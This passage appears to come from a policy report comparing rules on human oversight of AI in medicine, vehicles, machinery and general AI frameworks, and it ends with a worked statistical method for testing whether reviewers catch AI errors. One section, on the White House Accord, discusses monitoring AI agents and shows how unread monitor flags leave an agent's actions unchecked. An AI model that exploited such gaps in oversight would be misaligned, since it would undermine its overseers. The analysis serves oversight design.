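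The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices is less settled. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the January 2025 draft covers a product's whole life and its user interface. In the draft, the FDA asks companies to describe the intended users and how the device fits into their work, and to explain in the labelling what the AI does, how well it performs and where its limits lie. The agency also recognises that companies may need to test the human-AI team as well as the software. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has made finishing this guidance a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

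FDA also published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026. Under the approach in the paper, FDA would judge these devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). A device's independence matters for human factors because it determines how much a doctor has left to check.

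Beyond testing whether people can operate the device, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* calls for tests of whether AI recommendations bias users' decisions, disrupt their work or add to their workload. For the heart monitor, such a test would give patients some wrong advice and measure how often they followed it.

### How the rules for cars turn inattention into seconds

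Driver-assistance systems steer and control speed while the driver supervises. A forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle rules that apply in the EU, Japan and other countries, but not in the United States. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that leave the driver responsible throughout. It acknowledges that the better such a system works, the less closely drivers tend to supervise it.

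The car must therefore monitor the driver's hands and eyes. The original version of the regulation sets the following limits for a driver who looks away while the car is travelling faster than 10 km/h. The distances assume a speed of 120 km/h.

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must have done by then | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Told the driver to look at the road | 170 m |
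| 8 seconds | Given a stronger warning, with sound or vibration | 270 m |
| 13 seconds | Told the driver to take over immediately | 430 m |
| 18 seconds | Started to bring itself to a safe stop | 600 m |

The first warning must come within 5 seconds of the driver letting go of the wheel, or within 10 if the car can confirm that the driver is watching the road. If the car has to start an emergency stop more than once, the manufacturer must have a way of disabling the system for the rest of the drive. Other limits reflect people's strength and speed. Drivers must be able to override the steering with no more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag. A glance back at the road must last at least a fifth of a second to count as renewed attention.

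An authority can use these numbers to test a car without deciding what "effective" supervision means. The manufacturer documents its system, and approval combines an audit, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring after sale.

The five-second limit is controversial. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (Mütze, 2024), written for the road safety group European Transport Safety Council, cites a study in which glances of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. Mütze wanted a limit of two seconds, or at most the 3.5 seconds that EU rules on distraction warnings normally allow at higher speeds, but the countries kept the five-second limit. A shorter limit would catch more dangerous glances but would also produce more warnings, which drivers might learn to ignore. That is a reason to test different limits with drivers, but it doesn't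 show that five seconds is safe.

Mütze's group did win the related argument that manufacturers shouldn't be allowed to treat the dashboard as an area drivers need to watch. A long look at the touchscreen therefore triggers a warning even if the screen shows driving information. The regulation also acknowledges that cameras can't directly detect whether a driver facing the road is paying attention to it.

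UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself and the driver doesn't have to watch the road. After signalling the driver to take back control, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts to stop by itself. A driver can grab the steering wheel in that time, but one who has lost situation awareness may need longer to understand the traffic.

### What crash investigators found

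The Dutch Safety Board examined several crashes in a two-year investigation that ended in 2019. As Mütze recounts, it found that drivers overestimated and misunderstood driver assistance systems, and that the European rules of the time did little to keep drivers attentive. The rules only required the car to check for hands on the wheel. The first warning could come 15 seconds after the driver let go, and the car could travel for a minute, or two kilometres at 120 km/h, before the system switched off.

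The US National Transportation Safety Board reached a similar conclusion after investigating a crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018. Tesla's Autopilot had steered a car out of its lane and towards a barrier, and the driver, probably distracted by a game on his phone, did not react. The board blamed Autopilot's limitations and the driver's distraction and over-reliance on the system, and found that Tesla had not monitored the driver effectively. After an earlier fatal crash in Florida, it had urged manufacturers to find better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention, and to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. After Mountain View, it also asked the US road safety regulator to work on performance standards for driver monitoring.

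The UN regulation now sets standards of this kind, and a car that tracks the driver's eyes would detect someone looking down at a phone. But such monitoring doesn't show that drivers supervise the system well. One study that Mütze cites found that drivers familiar with these systems were almost twice as likely to be distracted with the system on as when driving manually. This may be partly because people switch the system on when the road is easy, but distraction would still be dangerous if the road then became more difficult.

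UNECE's members have since widened what the systems may do. In June 2026 they adopted a second series of amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. The proposal for these amendments, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), strengthens driver monitoring and lets the car start manoeuvres itself on roads other than highways and when it doesn't prompt the driver to hold the wheel.

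At a meeting that January, China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. This explains the purpose of the amendments but doesn't answer the question. Norway also worried that hands-off driving would bring these systems too close to automated ones. Drivers may well find it harder to remember that they are responsible when they can take their hands off the wheel and the car changes lanes without their confirmation.

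For driverless vehicles, UNECE instead adopted a regulation in June 2026 under which manufacturers must present a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A driver's attention cannot serve as a safeguard in these vehicles, much as at EASA's highest level of automation.

### Machinery and the gap left by the AI Act

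The EU's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, applies from January 2027 and contains a short section on ergonomics. Manufacturers must reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and physical and psychological stress to the minimum possible. They must allow for differences in people's size, strength and stamina, and avoid machine-paced work and monitoring tasks that require long concentration. If a machine's behaviour evolves through learning, its interface must suit the people likely to use it. Where relevant, the machine must also communicate its planned actions, and the reasons for them, in a way operators can understand.

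The rule on long concentration is notable given Bainbridge's work, because it directs designers to avoid one of the jobs that people do worst. Article 14 of the AI Act, by contrast, requires providers to make oversight possible. If a factory wants one worker to watch six AI-controlled robots for a whole shift and stop any that behaves oddly, then on a strict reading the manufacturer should redesign that job, for example by having the robots stop themselves and call the worker. But the regulation sets no maximum time for monitoring and requires no test of how many faults workers notice, so a manufacturer could also decide that regular breaks are enough.

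AI that performs a safety function in a machine would originally have had to meet both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's high-risk rules. The law firm Cooley explains that the 2026 amendments ended this overlap by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Most of the high-risk provisions, including the articles on human oversight and deployers' duties, therefore no longer apply to it directly. Instead, the European Commission must adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, that add health and safety requirements for AI to the Machinery Regulation.

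The Machinery Regulation's ergonomics section already covers fatigue and understandable behaviour. It doesn't mention automation bias, or require factories to give workers the competence, authority and support that Article 26 of the AI Act requires of deployers. Delegated acts that amend product requirements can easily address automation bias, for example by requiring tests of whether workers notice a robot's mistakes. Duties on factories are harder to add because the Regulation mainly binds manufacturers, so those duties would have to come largely from workplace safety laws.

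### Who checks, and who looks again after an update

| Sector | What the rules measure | Who checks | After a software update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices (US) | Errors and understanding in a test with representative users | The manufacturer, and the FDA where it reviews the results | A new user test if the change affects critical tasks and existing evidence isn't enough |
| Driver assistance (UN rules) | Seconds without hands or eyes, and the car's response | A national approval authority | Software identification and monitoring in use, but no routine repeat test with drivers |
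| Machinery (EU) | No set measure of human performance | Usually the manufacturer; an outside body for safety functions that learn | A new assessment if an unplanned change creates a hazard or raises a risk enough to need new safeguards |

Of these, only the medical rules regularly produce evidence about what users do. The vehicle rules are easier to enforce, and they protect people throughout a car's life because the monitoring never stops. Their main weakness is that they measure attention by where drivers look. The amended regulation requires manufacturers to report collisions that happen while the system is on if someone needs medical help or an airbag goes off. Such reports would reveal little about near misses or about drivers who stopped paying attention but didn't crash. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom proposed in May 2026 that manufacturers show at least every three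 years that their safety management still complies.

Updates are a weak point even in medicine. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a company's original application can include a plan for future changes to its AI software. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. Patients can benefit sooner from better software, but the users in the original test never saw the later versions.

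The FDA's lesion-detection example shows how a change could escape attention. Suppose the new algorithm finds 5% more growths but also marks six harmless spots per examination instead of two. A doctor who does ten examinations a day would have to dismiss 60 false marks instead of 20, and might start dismissing real ones too. Because the screen looks the same, the company could decide that the change needs only a short summary. If the labelling stated the rate of false marks, as the draft AI guidance might encourage, the update would also change the labelling, and the company would at least have to explain whether the change affects a critical task. HFES goes further and recommends new training for users after any software update. Retraining would waste doctors' time after small changes, but a threefold rise in false marks would justify both training and a new test with doctors.

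## General AI frameworks in the United States and other countries

Aviation, medical and vehicle rules are written for known tasks, such as landing an airliner or responding to a heart monitor's warning. Governments outside the EU have also written general AI frameworks, which cover products without such sector rules, like hiring software. Most of these frameworks call for organisations to assign oversight and train staff, but they rarely call for measuring whether the oversight works. Several bind only government agencies.

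### The NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. The framework is voluntary. It lists outcomes that an organisation should achieve under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage), and each heading includes something about people:

- Govern 3.2 asks for policies that "define and differentiate roles and responsibilities for human-AI configurations". A human-AI configuration is the way a person and a system share a task, anywhere from fully manual to fully autonomous.
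- Map 3.4 asks for processes for "operator and practitioner proficiency", which the organisation should define, assess and document. Map 3.5 asks for the same treatment of human oversight.
- Measure 2.2 says that evaluations involving human subjects should be representative of the relevant population.
- Manage 2.4 asks the organisation to assign responsibility for being able to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that departs from its intended use.

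Map 3.4 covers some of the personnel and training domains of human systems integration. A hospital that took it seriously would check whether its nurses can tell when a sepsis score is unreliable. But the provision calls for an assessment of the hospital's *processes* for proficiency, so a hospital could also meet it by reviewing its training course without testing any nurses. Measure 2.2 has a similar gap. It specifies who should take part in tests with people but doesn't call for such tests.

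NIST's 2024 companion document on generative AI names human-AI configuration as one of twelve risks, under which it lists "algorithmic aversion, automation bias, over-reliance, or emotional entanglement". Algorithmic aversion means rejecting a system's output too readily. The EU's AI Act names only the opposite error, automation bias, so a company that follows NIST has more reason to count the times users wrongly override the system as well as the times they miss its mistakes.

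Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the companion document or a similar recognised framework. This defence is weaker than the EU's presumption of conformity, but it gives companies a reason to keep records of voluntary work.

### Rules for US federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which required federal agencies to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI within a year. AI is high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. A sepsis alert in a Department of Veterans Affairs hospital would probably qualify.

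The memorandum requires the agency to ensure that operators of such a system have enough training to interpret and act on its output. It also requires suitable human oversight and, where practicable, an "appropriate fail-safe" that limits the risk of serious harm. Before deployment, the agency must test the system in a way that reflects "expected real-world outcomes" and complete an impact assessment, which someone who did not work on the system must review. The agency must also seek feedback from end users and the public where appropriate.

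These duties cover more of the human systems integration process than most general AI rules do. An agency that tested the sepsis alert with its own night staff would satisfy several of them. But it could also comply by testing the software on old patient records, giving nurses an online course and describing a senior doctor as the overseer. The memorandum gives no measure of adequate training or oversight, and doesn't require the agency to work out how many people it needs.

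An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't meet the minimum practices. This sanction is stronger than those in most company rules, but the agency largely judges its own compliance. Its chief AI officer can also exempt small pilots and can waive a practice in writing, for example because following it would seriously impede critical operations. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems, so a system like Patriot would fall under defence policy.

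### State laws

No general federal law imposes comparable duties on private companies. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump continues to oppose federal AI legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. States have passed narrower laws, particularly on chatbots and automated decisions.

Colorado narrowed its AI law before it took effect. The 2024 law would have required organisations to run a risk management programme for AI used in important decisions such as hiring, and to offer people an appeal with human review where technically feasible. Legislators first postponed the law from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one on automated decisions, which starts on 1 January 2027. The new law keeps an opportunity for human review after an adverse decision but drops the broader risk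 management duties. Reviewers can still correct individual cases on appeal, but without a risk management programme an organisation might not find out if its reviewers are missing most errors.

California has gone furthest in defining what a human reviewer must do. Its privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making apply when a business uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, a person in a significant decision. A business that already uses such technology has until 1 January 2027 to comply with duties that include telling people about it and, with exceptions, letting them opt out. These duties don't apply if a person is sufficiently involved, which means that the reviewer must:

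- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse it, along with any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision

At the retailer whose recruiters check rejections by CV-sorting software, a recruiter who opens each file, reads the CV and can restore the applicant probably meets these conditions in California, but one who confirms a rejection every five seconds probably doesn't. Because meeting the conditions removes the duties altogether, the retailer has a reason to carry out real review, but also a reason to describe superficial review as real. The European Commission's draft guidelines avoid this second incentive because a human reviewer doesn't change whether a system is high-risk, but they also give a company no lighter treatment for reviewing well.

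A recruiter could also meet all three California conditions and still miss most of the suitable applicants, as the retailer's recruiters did when they spent a minute and a half on each file. The conditions describe what a reviewer does but don't require anyone to test how often the reviewer is right.

Some state rules require a particular qualification instead. Under a California law in force since 2025, when a health insurer uses AI to review claims, only a licensed physician or other competent health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. This requirement is easy to check and ensures that the reviewer could do the task unaided, which research on human-AI combinations suggests is valuable. However, the law doesn't limit how many refusals a reviewer may sign per hour.

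### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which later announcements list under SpaceX. "Super intelligence" here refers broadly to AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord, which is about a page long and has four layers. First, companies that train and deploy the most capable models, known as frontier models, should have internal controls that monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Second, an internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls.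 Fourth, an independent board committee should oversee all of this.

The Accord originally had no dates. After a meeting with the government's AI task force in December, the companies agreed to the following, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
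| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aimed to hold a meeting of the board committee that reviews compliance |

The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the Accord as formalising industry self-regulation, with a vague reference to possible future laws. Public deadlines, such as the one to hire an auditor by New Year, do make failure easier to notice.

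Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. The US nuclear regulator already bars people who worked on a control room from running its final test, a simple version of the remedy.

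As reported, the Accord's terms mention the companies' own staff, auditors and directors, but not operators or users. A possible defence of this omission is that the Accord concerns dangerous model behaviour, and that hospitals and retailers are responsible for their own staff. That defence is weakened because the companies' safety teams also supervise automated systems and can be overloaded too.

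Suppose a company's monitoring software flags 400 suspicious actions by its AI agents each day, and an analyst needs ten minutes to examine each one. Five analysts working eight hours each can examine 240, so 160 go unread. An auditor who tested only whether the software raises flags would report that the control works. The minimum standards due in January could prevent this by limiting unread flags and setting a deadline for responding to serious ones. The companies could also adopt such limits without waiting for a law.

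### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, binds private companies. Article 34 requires those that provide "high-impact" AI, or products and services that use it, to have plans for managing risks and for protecting users, explain the system's results as far as is technically feasible, and keep documents on their safety measures. They must also arrange "human management and supervision" of the AI. High-impact uses include medical devices, hiring and lending.

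The Korean Act sets out the supervision duty much more briefly than Article 14 of the EU Act does. It doesn't list what supervisors must be able to understand or do, and it doesn't mention automation bias. It puts the duties on businesses that develop or offer AI. Someone who only receives an AI product or service is a "user", so a hospital that buys a sepsis alert for its own staff may have no duty to organise their supervision of the alert.

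Penalties are mild, with fines of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000). A company that supervises its system badly would normally be fined only after ignoring an order to correct the problem. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. Correction orders could still be useful, because an official could tell a company exactly which supervision to improve, while the Act is worded only in general terms.

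### Australia's technical standard

The Australian government's AI technical standard for its own agencies is far more detailed, with 148 criteria marked as required or recommended. *Statement 10*, on human-centred design, includes a required criterion on human oversight and control. Agencies must identify which situations a person needs to monitor, which the system should escalate for approval, and which should "trigger transfer of control" to a supervisor or operator. They must also define how authorised staff can intervene in time and match each oversight measure to the risk it reduces.

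That last step could expose oversight that has no practical effect. For example, an agency that has an official approve every benefit payment would have to name the error the official is supposed to catch. If the official sees the same data as the software and has 20 seconds to decide, the agency might find that the approval reduces no particular risk.

The criterion also directs agencies to address lost vigilance. They must work out when a supervisor is likely to stop paying attention, and build in ways for the system to win that attention back. Few general AI frameworks address this problem so directly. The remedy is only partly convincing, since an alarm can restore attention but not situation awareness.

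How the standard ranks its criteria is revealing:

| Required | Recommended |
|---|---|
| Regular training for end users and staff | Reducing over-reliance, under-reliance and aversion |
| Defining human oversight and control | Involving users in the design process |
| Testing whether people can control the system | |
| Acceptance tests with a diverse range of end users in realistic scenarios | |
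| Monitoring how people and the system work together after deployment | |

An agency can therefore leave users out of the design and first involve them in an acceptance test, when changes are expensive. Hawley criticised the same pattern in US defence programmes. The required test still gives users a chance to reveal a serious problem before launch, but this helps only if someone is willing to delay the launch to fix it.

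The standard also calls for agencies to record implicit feedback, including whether users accept or reject recommendations. An agency could use these records to measure how often officials overrule the system. To measure how often officials are right to do so, it would also need to establish the correct answer in a sample of cases, which it could do during the required monitoring.

### Canada and the United Kingdom

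Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has bound federal departments since before the recent wave of AI laws. A department answers a questionnaire about its system, receives an impact level from I to IV and publishes the result. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. The directive also requires training that enables employees to "review, explain and oversee" the system. Level II requires documentation, Level III adds training courses, and Level IV requires recurring courses and a way to verify that staff have completed them.

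Linking training to risk is sensible because it spares a department that automates routine letters the work needed for decisions on people's liberty. But completing a course doesn't prove that an official can spot a wrong recommendation. A forced-error test like the one AESIA recommends would provide most of the missing evidence.

The United Kingdom has no general AI law, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 covers significant decisions about people made with "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations must tell the person about such a decision and let them contest it and obtain human intervention. As in California, a company can avoid these duties by giving a human a meaningful role in the decision. The British Act gives less detail than California's rules about what counts as meaningful, so companies must rely more on the data protection regulator's guidance to know whether a hurried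 check is enough.

### International principles

The Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on AI requires states that join it to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and risks. It binds governments, which decide what to demand of organisations, and it sets no requirements for staffing, training or testing. The AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, are not binding. Since their 2024 revision, they have called for safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight" and for ways to override, repair or safely retire systems that cause undue harm. They take effect mainly through national laws and standards that borrow their terms.

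None of these instruments sets a level of performance that the people overseeing an AI system must reach.

| Instrument | Binding? | Kind of requirement on people | Who must act | Evidence due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | No, but its companion document can support a defence in Texas | Process | Any organisation that adopts it | Its own records of roles, proficiency and oversight |
| US budget office memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, for federal agencies | Process, plus a fail-safe (design) | Agencies using high-impact AI | Test results, impact assessment, written waivers |
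| California automated-decision rules | Yes; existing users have until January 2027 | Process | Businesses under the state's privacy law | Notices and a risk assessment |
| Colorado's replacement law | Yes, from January 2027 | Process | Developers and deployers | Notices and records of compliance |
| White House Accord | No | None on operators or users, as reported | Six AI companies | An external assessment and reports to a board committee |
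| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes | Process | Companies offering high-impact AI | Documents on safety measures, including supervision |
| Australian technical standard | For government agencies only | Process and design | Agencies | Defined oversight measures, user tests, monitoring results |
| Canadian directive | Yes, for federal departments | Process | Departments automating decisions | Published impact assessment; proof of training at Level IV |
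| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Yes | Process | Organisations making significant automated decisions | Information for the person affected |
| Council of Europe convention | For states that join | Process, left to national law | Governments | Reports to the other parties |
| OECD principles | No | General principles | Governments and organisations | None |

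## How to test whether people can work safely with an AI system

Even if a law set a level of performance for the people overseeing an AI system, somebody would have to measure whether they reach it. When nobody can check a requirement, companies tend to meet it with paperwork, because they can always write a document describing their oversight. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, observe that testers have concentrated on the performance and reliability of the technology rather than on how it works with its operators.

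### Checklists and experiments

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to check compliance with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. An auditor can use a checklist to check whether the overseer has been told that people tend to trust AI too much, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. Alternatively, researchers can have overseers monitor the system for a set period and record whether they notice wrong outputs, step in when they should and override the right outputs.

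Checklists take little effort, and a company can know in advance whether it will pass. But the retailer in the earlier hiring example could tick all three items even though its recruiters rescued only 12 of 40 suitable applicants. A longer list would help somewhat. For example, it could limit how long one person may supervise without a break, which is easy to check and supported by research on vigilance. However, Langer and colleagues point out that one could keep adding items forever, such as the overseer's skills and working conditions.

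Experiments show what people actually do, but they take time and need staff who know how to run user studies. A result from one workplace may not hold in another, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the experiments. Requiring them would be hard on small companies, but so are vague requirements, because a small company can't tell whether it complies. Vague requirements also let less scrupulous companies defend almost any arrangement after the fact as the best one available.

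Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. That rule would miss the retailer, whose checklist result is clear but wrong. It would be safer to require an experiment wherever a missed error could do serious harm, and to record its result on the checklist. Checking what share of known errors the overseers caught is about as easy for an auditor as checking whether there is a stop button.

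### Setting up a test

Suppose a hospital wants to use AI software that proposes drug doses for night-duty doctors to approve or change. All the numbers in this example are invented. The supplier tested the software on a representative set of past cases, and it proposed a wrong dose in 2% of them.

The hospital first defines who will use the software and under what conditions. Both permanent and temporary doctors will use it at night, with other patients to see and frequent pager interruptions, so the test needs to include both groups and recreate these conditions. Participants get only the training that real users will get. Before the test, the hospital writes down what counts as a failure, such as approving a dose that could kill the patient.

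Next, the testers include some outputs they know to be wrong. The hospital's earlier test of sepsis alerts used only true alerts, so it could show how fast nurses responded but not whether they would notice a mistake. Real errors from the software's past output work best, because invented ones are often too obvious. A panel of pharmacists agrees on the right dose for each case, and the testers drop any case on which the panel can't agree. Agreeing on which outputs are wrong is much harder for fairness, because it has several definitions that can't all be satisfied at once, as Langer and colleagues note.

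Testers have to compromise on the number of errors. If 30 doctors handle 20 cases each and the software errs at its usual rate of 2%, the whole test will contain only 12 errors. The testers therefore seed two errors per doctor, which gives 60 in 600 cases. But errors are then five times as common as in real work, and doctors who keep finding them will probably look harder. The testers can reduce this effect by keeping the number secret and putting long runs of correct doses before an error. The order matters because participants in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues were much more alert just after a visible failure.

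Each doctor also handles 20 comparable cases without the software. Half the doctors start with it and half without it, so practice doesn't favour either condition. The testers swap the two sets of cases between the groups, in case one set is harder.

### What to measure

| Measure | Definition | How testers take it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Share of wrong outputs that the person rejects or corrects | Compare each decision with the panel's answer |
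| Wrongful override | Share of correct outputs that the person replaces with a wrong answer | The same comparison, on the cases where the software was right |
| Response time | Time from the appearance of a wrong output to an action that prevents harm | Time stamps, set against the time available |
| Workload | How much of a person's capacity the job uses up | A questionnaire, a second task, and hours of work against hours available |
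| Situation awareness | Whether the person knows what is happening, what it means and what comes next | Questions during a pause, with the screens hidden |

Testers should also count how often doctors correct the errors they detect, because a doctor can spot a bad dose and then enter another bad one. They should report each type of error separately, because an average detection rate of 55% could mean that doctors catch nearly every misplaced decimal point but hardly any dangerous drug combinations.

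Average response times can be misleading. If three doctors correct an error in a drug order after one, two and three minutes and a fourth never notices it, the average of two minutes leaves out the most important case. It is better to report that three of the four acted within three minutes, and to compare that with the time available before a nurse gives the drug.

The usual workload questionnaire is NASA-TLX, in which people rate six things, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. These ratings are subjective, so testers often add a small second task, such as answering a pager. Slower responses suggest that the main task leaves little spare capacity.

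To measure situation awareness, testers stop the simulation without warning and ask doctors questions such as which patients have poor kidney function and whose dose is due next. Endsley found that people judge their own awareness badly, so testers can't just ask doctors how aware they feel. The pauses may make people more attentive, so it makes sense to use them in only some sessions.

### Comparing the pair with each alone

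Here are the hospital's results. The last column adjusts them to real work, where the software is wrong in 2% of cases instead of 10%.

| Who decides | Errors where the software was wrong (60 cases) | Errors where it was right (540 cases) | Expected error rate in real work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 60 (100%) | 0 | 2.0% |
| Doctors alone | 18 (30%) | 36 (6.7%) | 7.1% |
| Doctors with the software | 27 (45%) | 27 (5%) | 5.8% |

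The doctors made 54 errors with the software and 54 without it, but these totals understate its benefit because the test contained far too many cases where the software was wrong. With the real proportions, the software would reduce the doctors' error rate from 7.1% to 5.8%. The 5.8% comes from the residual-error formula given earlier, with doctors detecting 55% of the software's errors and wrongly overriding 5% of its correct doses.

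The column for wrong outputs also directly measures automation bias. Doctors erred in 30% of these cases without advice and in 45% with wrong advice, so the advice itself caused some of the errors. The draft European standard on human oversight has a heading on testing for automation bias, and a comparison like this would be a good way to do that testing.

In real work, the software alone has the lowest error rate, at 2%. The hospital had to take that figure from the supplier's trial because the testers set the software's error rate in the hospital's own test. On these numbers, review is still worthwhile if the software's errors are on average at least 4.5 times as harmful as wrongful overrides. Otherwise, the hospital could ask doctors to review only the riskiest drugs, or find out why they change so many correct doses.

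### How many participants are enough

Suppose the hospital's main worry is a tenfold overdose. If 15 doctors each encounter this error once in a test and all 15 stop it, the result does not prove that doctors will always stop it.

Let p be the true share of doctors who would miss the overdose. If the doctors act independently, the chance that n of them all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit for p is the value at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

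p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all 15 doctors in a test catch the overdose, the result is still compatible with a true miss rate of 18.1%, or nearly one doctor in five. If the true miss rate were 10%, about a fifth of such tests would produce a perfect score.

To show that the failure rate is below 5%, the hospital needs n doctors to succeed without a failure, where 0.95ⁿ is no more than 0.05. This value is 0.051 for 58 doctors and 0.0485 for 59, so the hospital needs 59.

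Small tests are good at revealing common problems, but they can't prove that a rare failure is rare. A problem that affects 18% of users has a 95% chance of appearing at least once among 15 participants. The FDA's minimum of 15 people per user group for medical devices is therefore suited to finding common problems.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The participants resemble the people who will use the system. Volunteers may be keener and more careful than average.
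- They act independently. If colleagues discuss the overdose between sessions, the later results are worth little.
- The test conditions resemble real work. No number of participants makes up for a quiet room if the ward is noisy.
- Each participant counts once. Having 15 doctors face four overdoses each gives 60 results but not 60 independent ones, because a careless doctor will tend to miss several.

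A standard correction divides the number of results by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of results per person and r is how similar one person's results are to each other, on a scale from 0 to 1. If r is 0.3, the 60 results are equivalent to about 32 independent ones, and a perfect score shows only that the failure rate is below roughly 9%.

All of this affects where to set the pass mark. If the rule is "at least 80% of errors detected", a company could pass by luck with a true detection rate of 70%. To demonstrate a rate of at least 80% with 95% confidence, it would need 54 detections in 60 independent results, or 90%.

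A rule that allows no failures can also lead the hospital to reject a good system. Suppose the true failure rate is 2%, below the limit of 5%. The chance of 59 successes in a row is only 30%, so the hospital would reject this acceptable system about 70% of the time. Allowing one or two failures reduces that risk, but the hospital then needs a larger test to be as confident that the failure rate is below 5%.

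| Failures allowed | Participants needed to show a rate below 5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |

The hospital would need these numbers for each group that might perform differently. Pooling 50 permanent doctors with nine temporary ones would provide very little evidence about the temporary ones. Few hospitals could find 59 temporary doctors, so the supplier would have to run the test across several hospitals, or the hospital would have to accept weaker evidence and add a safeguard such as a hard limit on doses. NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a proposed standard on AI testing states that people who receive test results need to understand that many findings will be probabilistic.

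### Repeating the test after updates

NIST also considers evaluation results valid only for a limited time, because AI systems and their surroundings both change. But repeating the full test for every update would take too much staff time, as with the sepsis alerts.

Most of that work is avoidable. The supplier can run every new version on the stored cases without any doctors. If the new version makes the same errors at the same rate and the screen hasn't changed, the old result probably still holds. If it makes a new kind of error, a small group of doctors can be tested on that kind alone. The hospital would repeat the full test when the doctors' task or screen changes, or when the software becomes so much more accurate that doctors may have stopped checking its output.

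Between tests, pharmacists could recheck a random sample of approved doses. If they found no errors in 200 doses, the 95% upper limit for the error rate would be about 1.5%. The sample would also reflect how doctors behave when they don't think anyone is watching.

### Human Readiness Levels

Engineers have long rated the maturity of a technology on a nine-step scale called Technology Readiness Levels. A technology can reach the top of that scale without anyone having checked that its users can cope with it. The Human Readiness Level scale, which the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approved as ANSI/HFES 400 in September 2021, is meant to fill that gap. Steelman and Handley, in *A Primer on the Human Readiness Level Scale (ANSI/HFES 400-2021)*, list the levels, which come down to this:

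| Level | What the developers have done | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reported basic principles of human performance and behaviour | Research |
| 2 | Defined concepts and guidelines centred on people | Research |
| 3 | Set requirements for supporting people's performance | Research |
| 4 | Finished modelling, tests of parts of the task, and comparisons of designs | Demonstration |
| 5 | Evaluated prototypes in realistic simulations of parts of the task | Demonstration |
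| 6 | Matured the design and demonstrated it in a realistic simulation or the real setting | Demonstration |
| 7 | Tested the design in the operational environment with representative users | Full-scale testing and use |
| 8 | Tested and approved the completed system in real operations with representative users | Full-scale testing and use |
| 9 | Used the system successfully in all intended conditions, while monitoring how people perform | Full-scale testing and use |

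The hospital's test in a simulated ward would support level 6. Level 7 would require doctors to use the software in its real setting.

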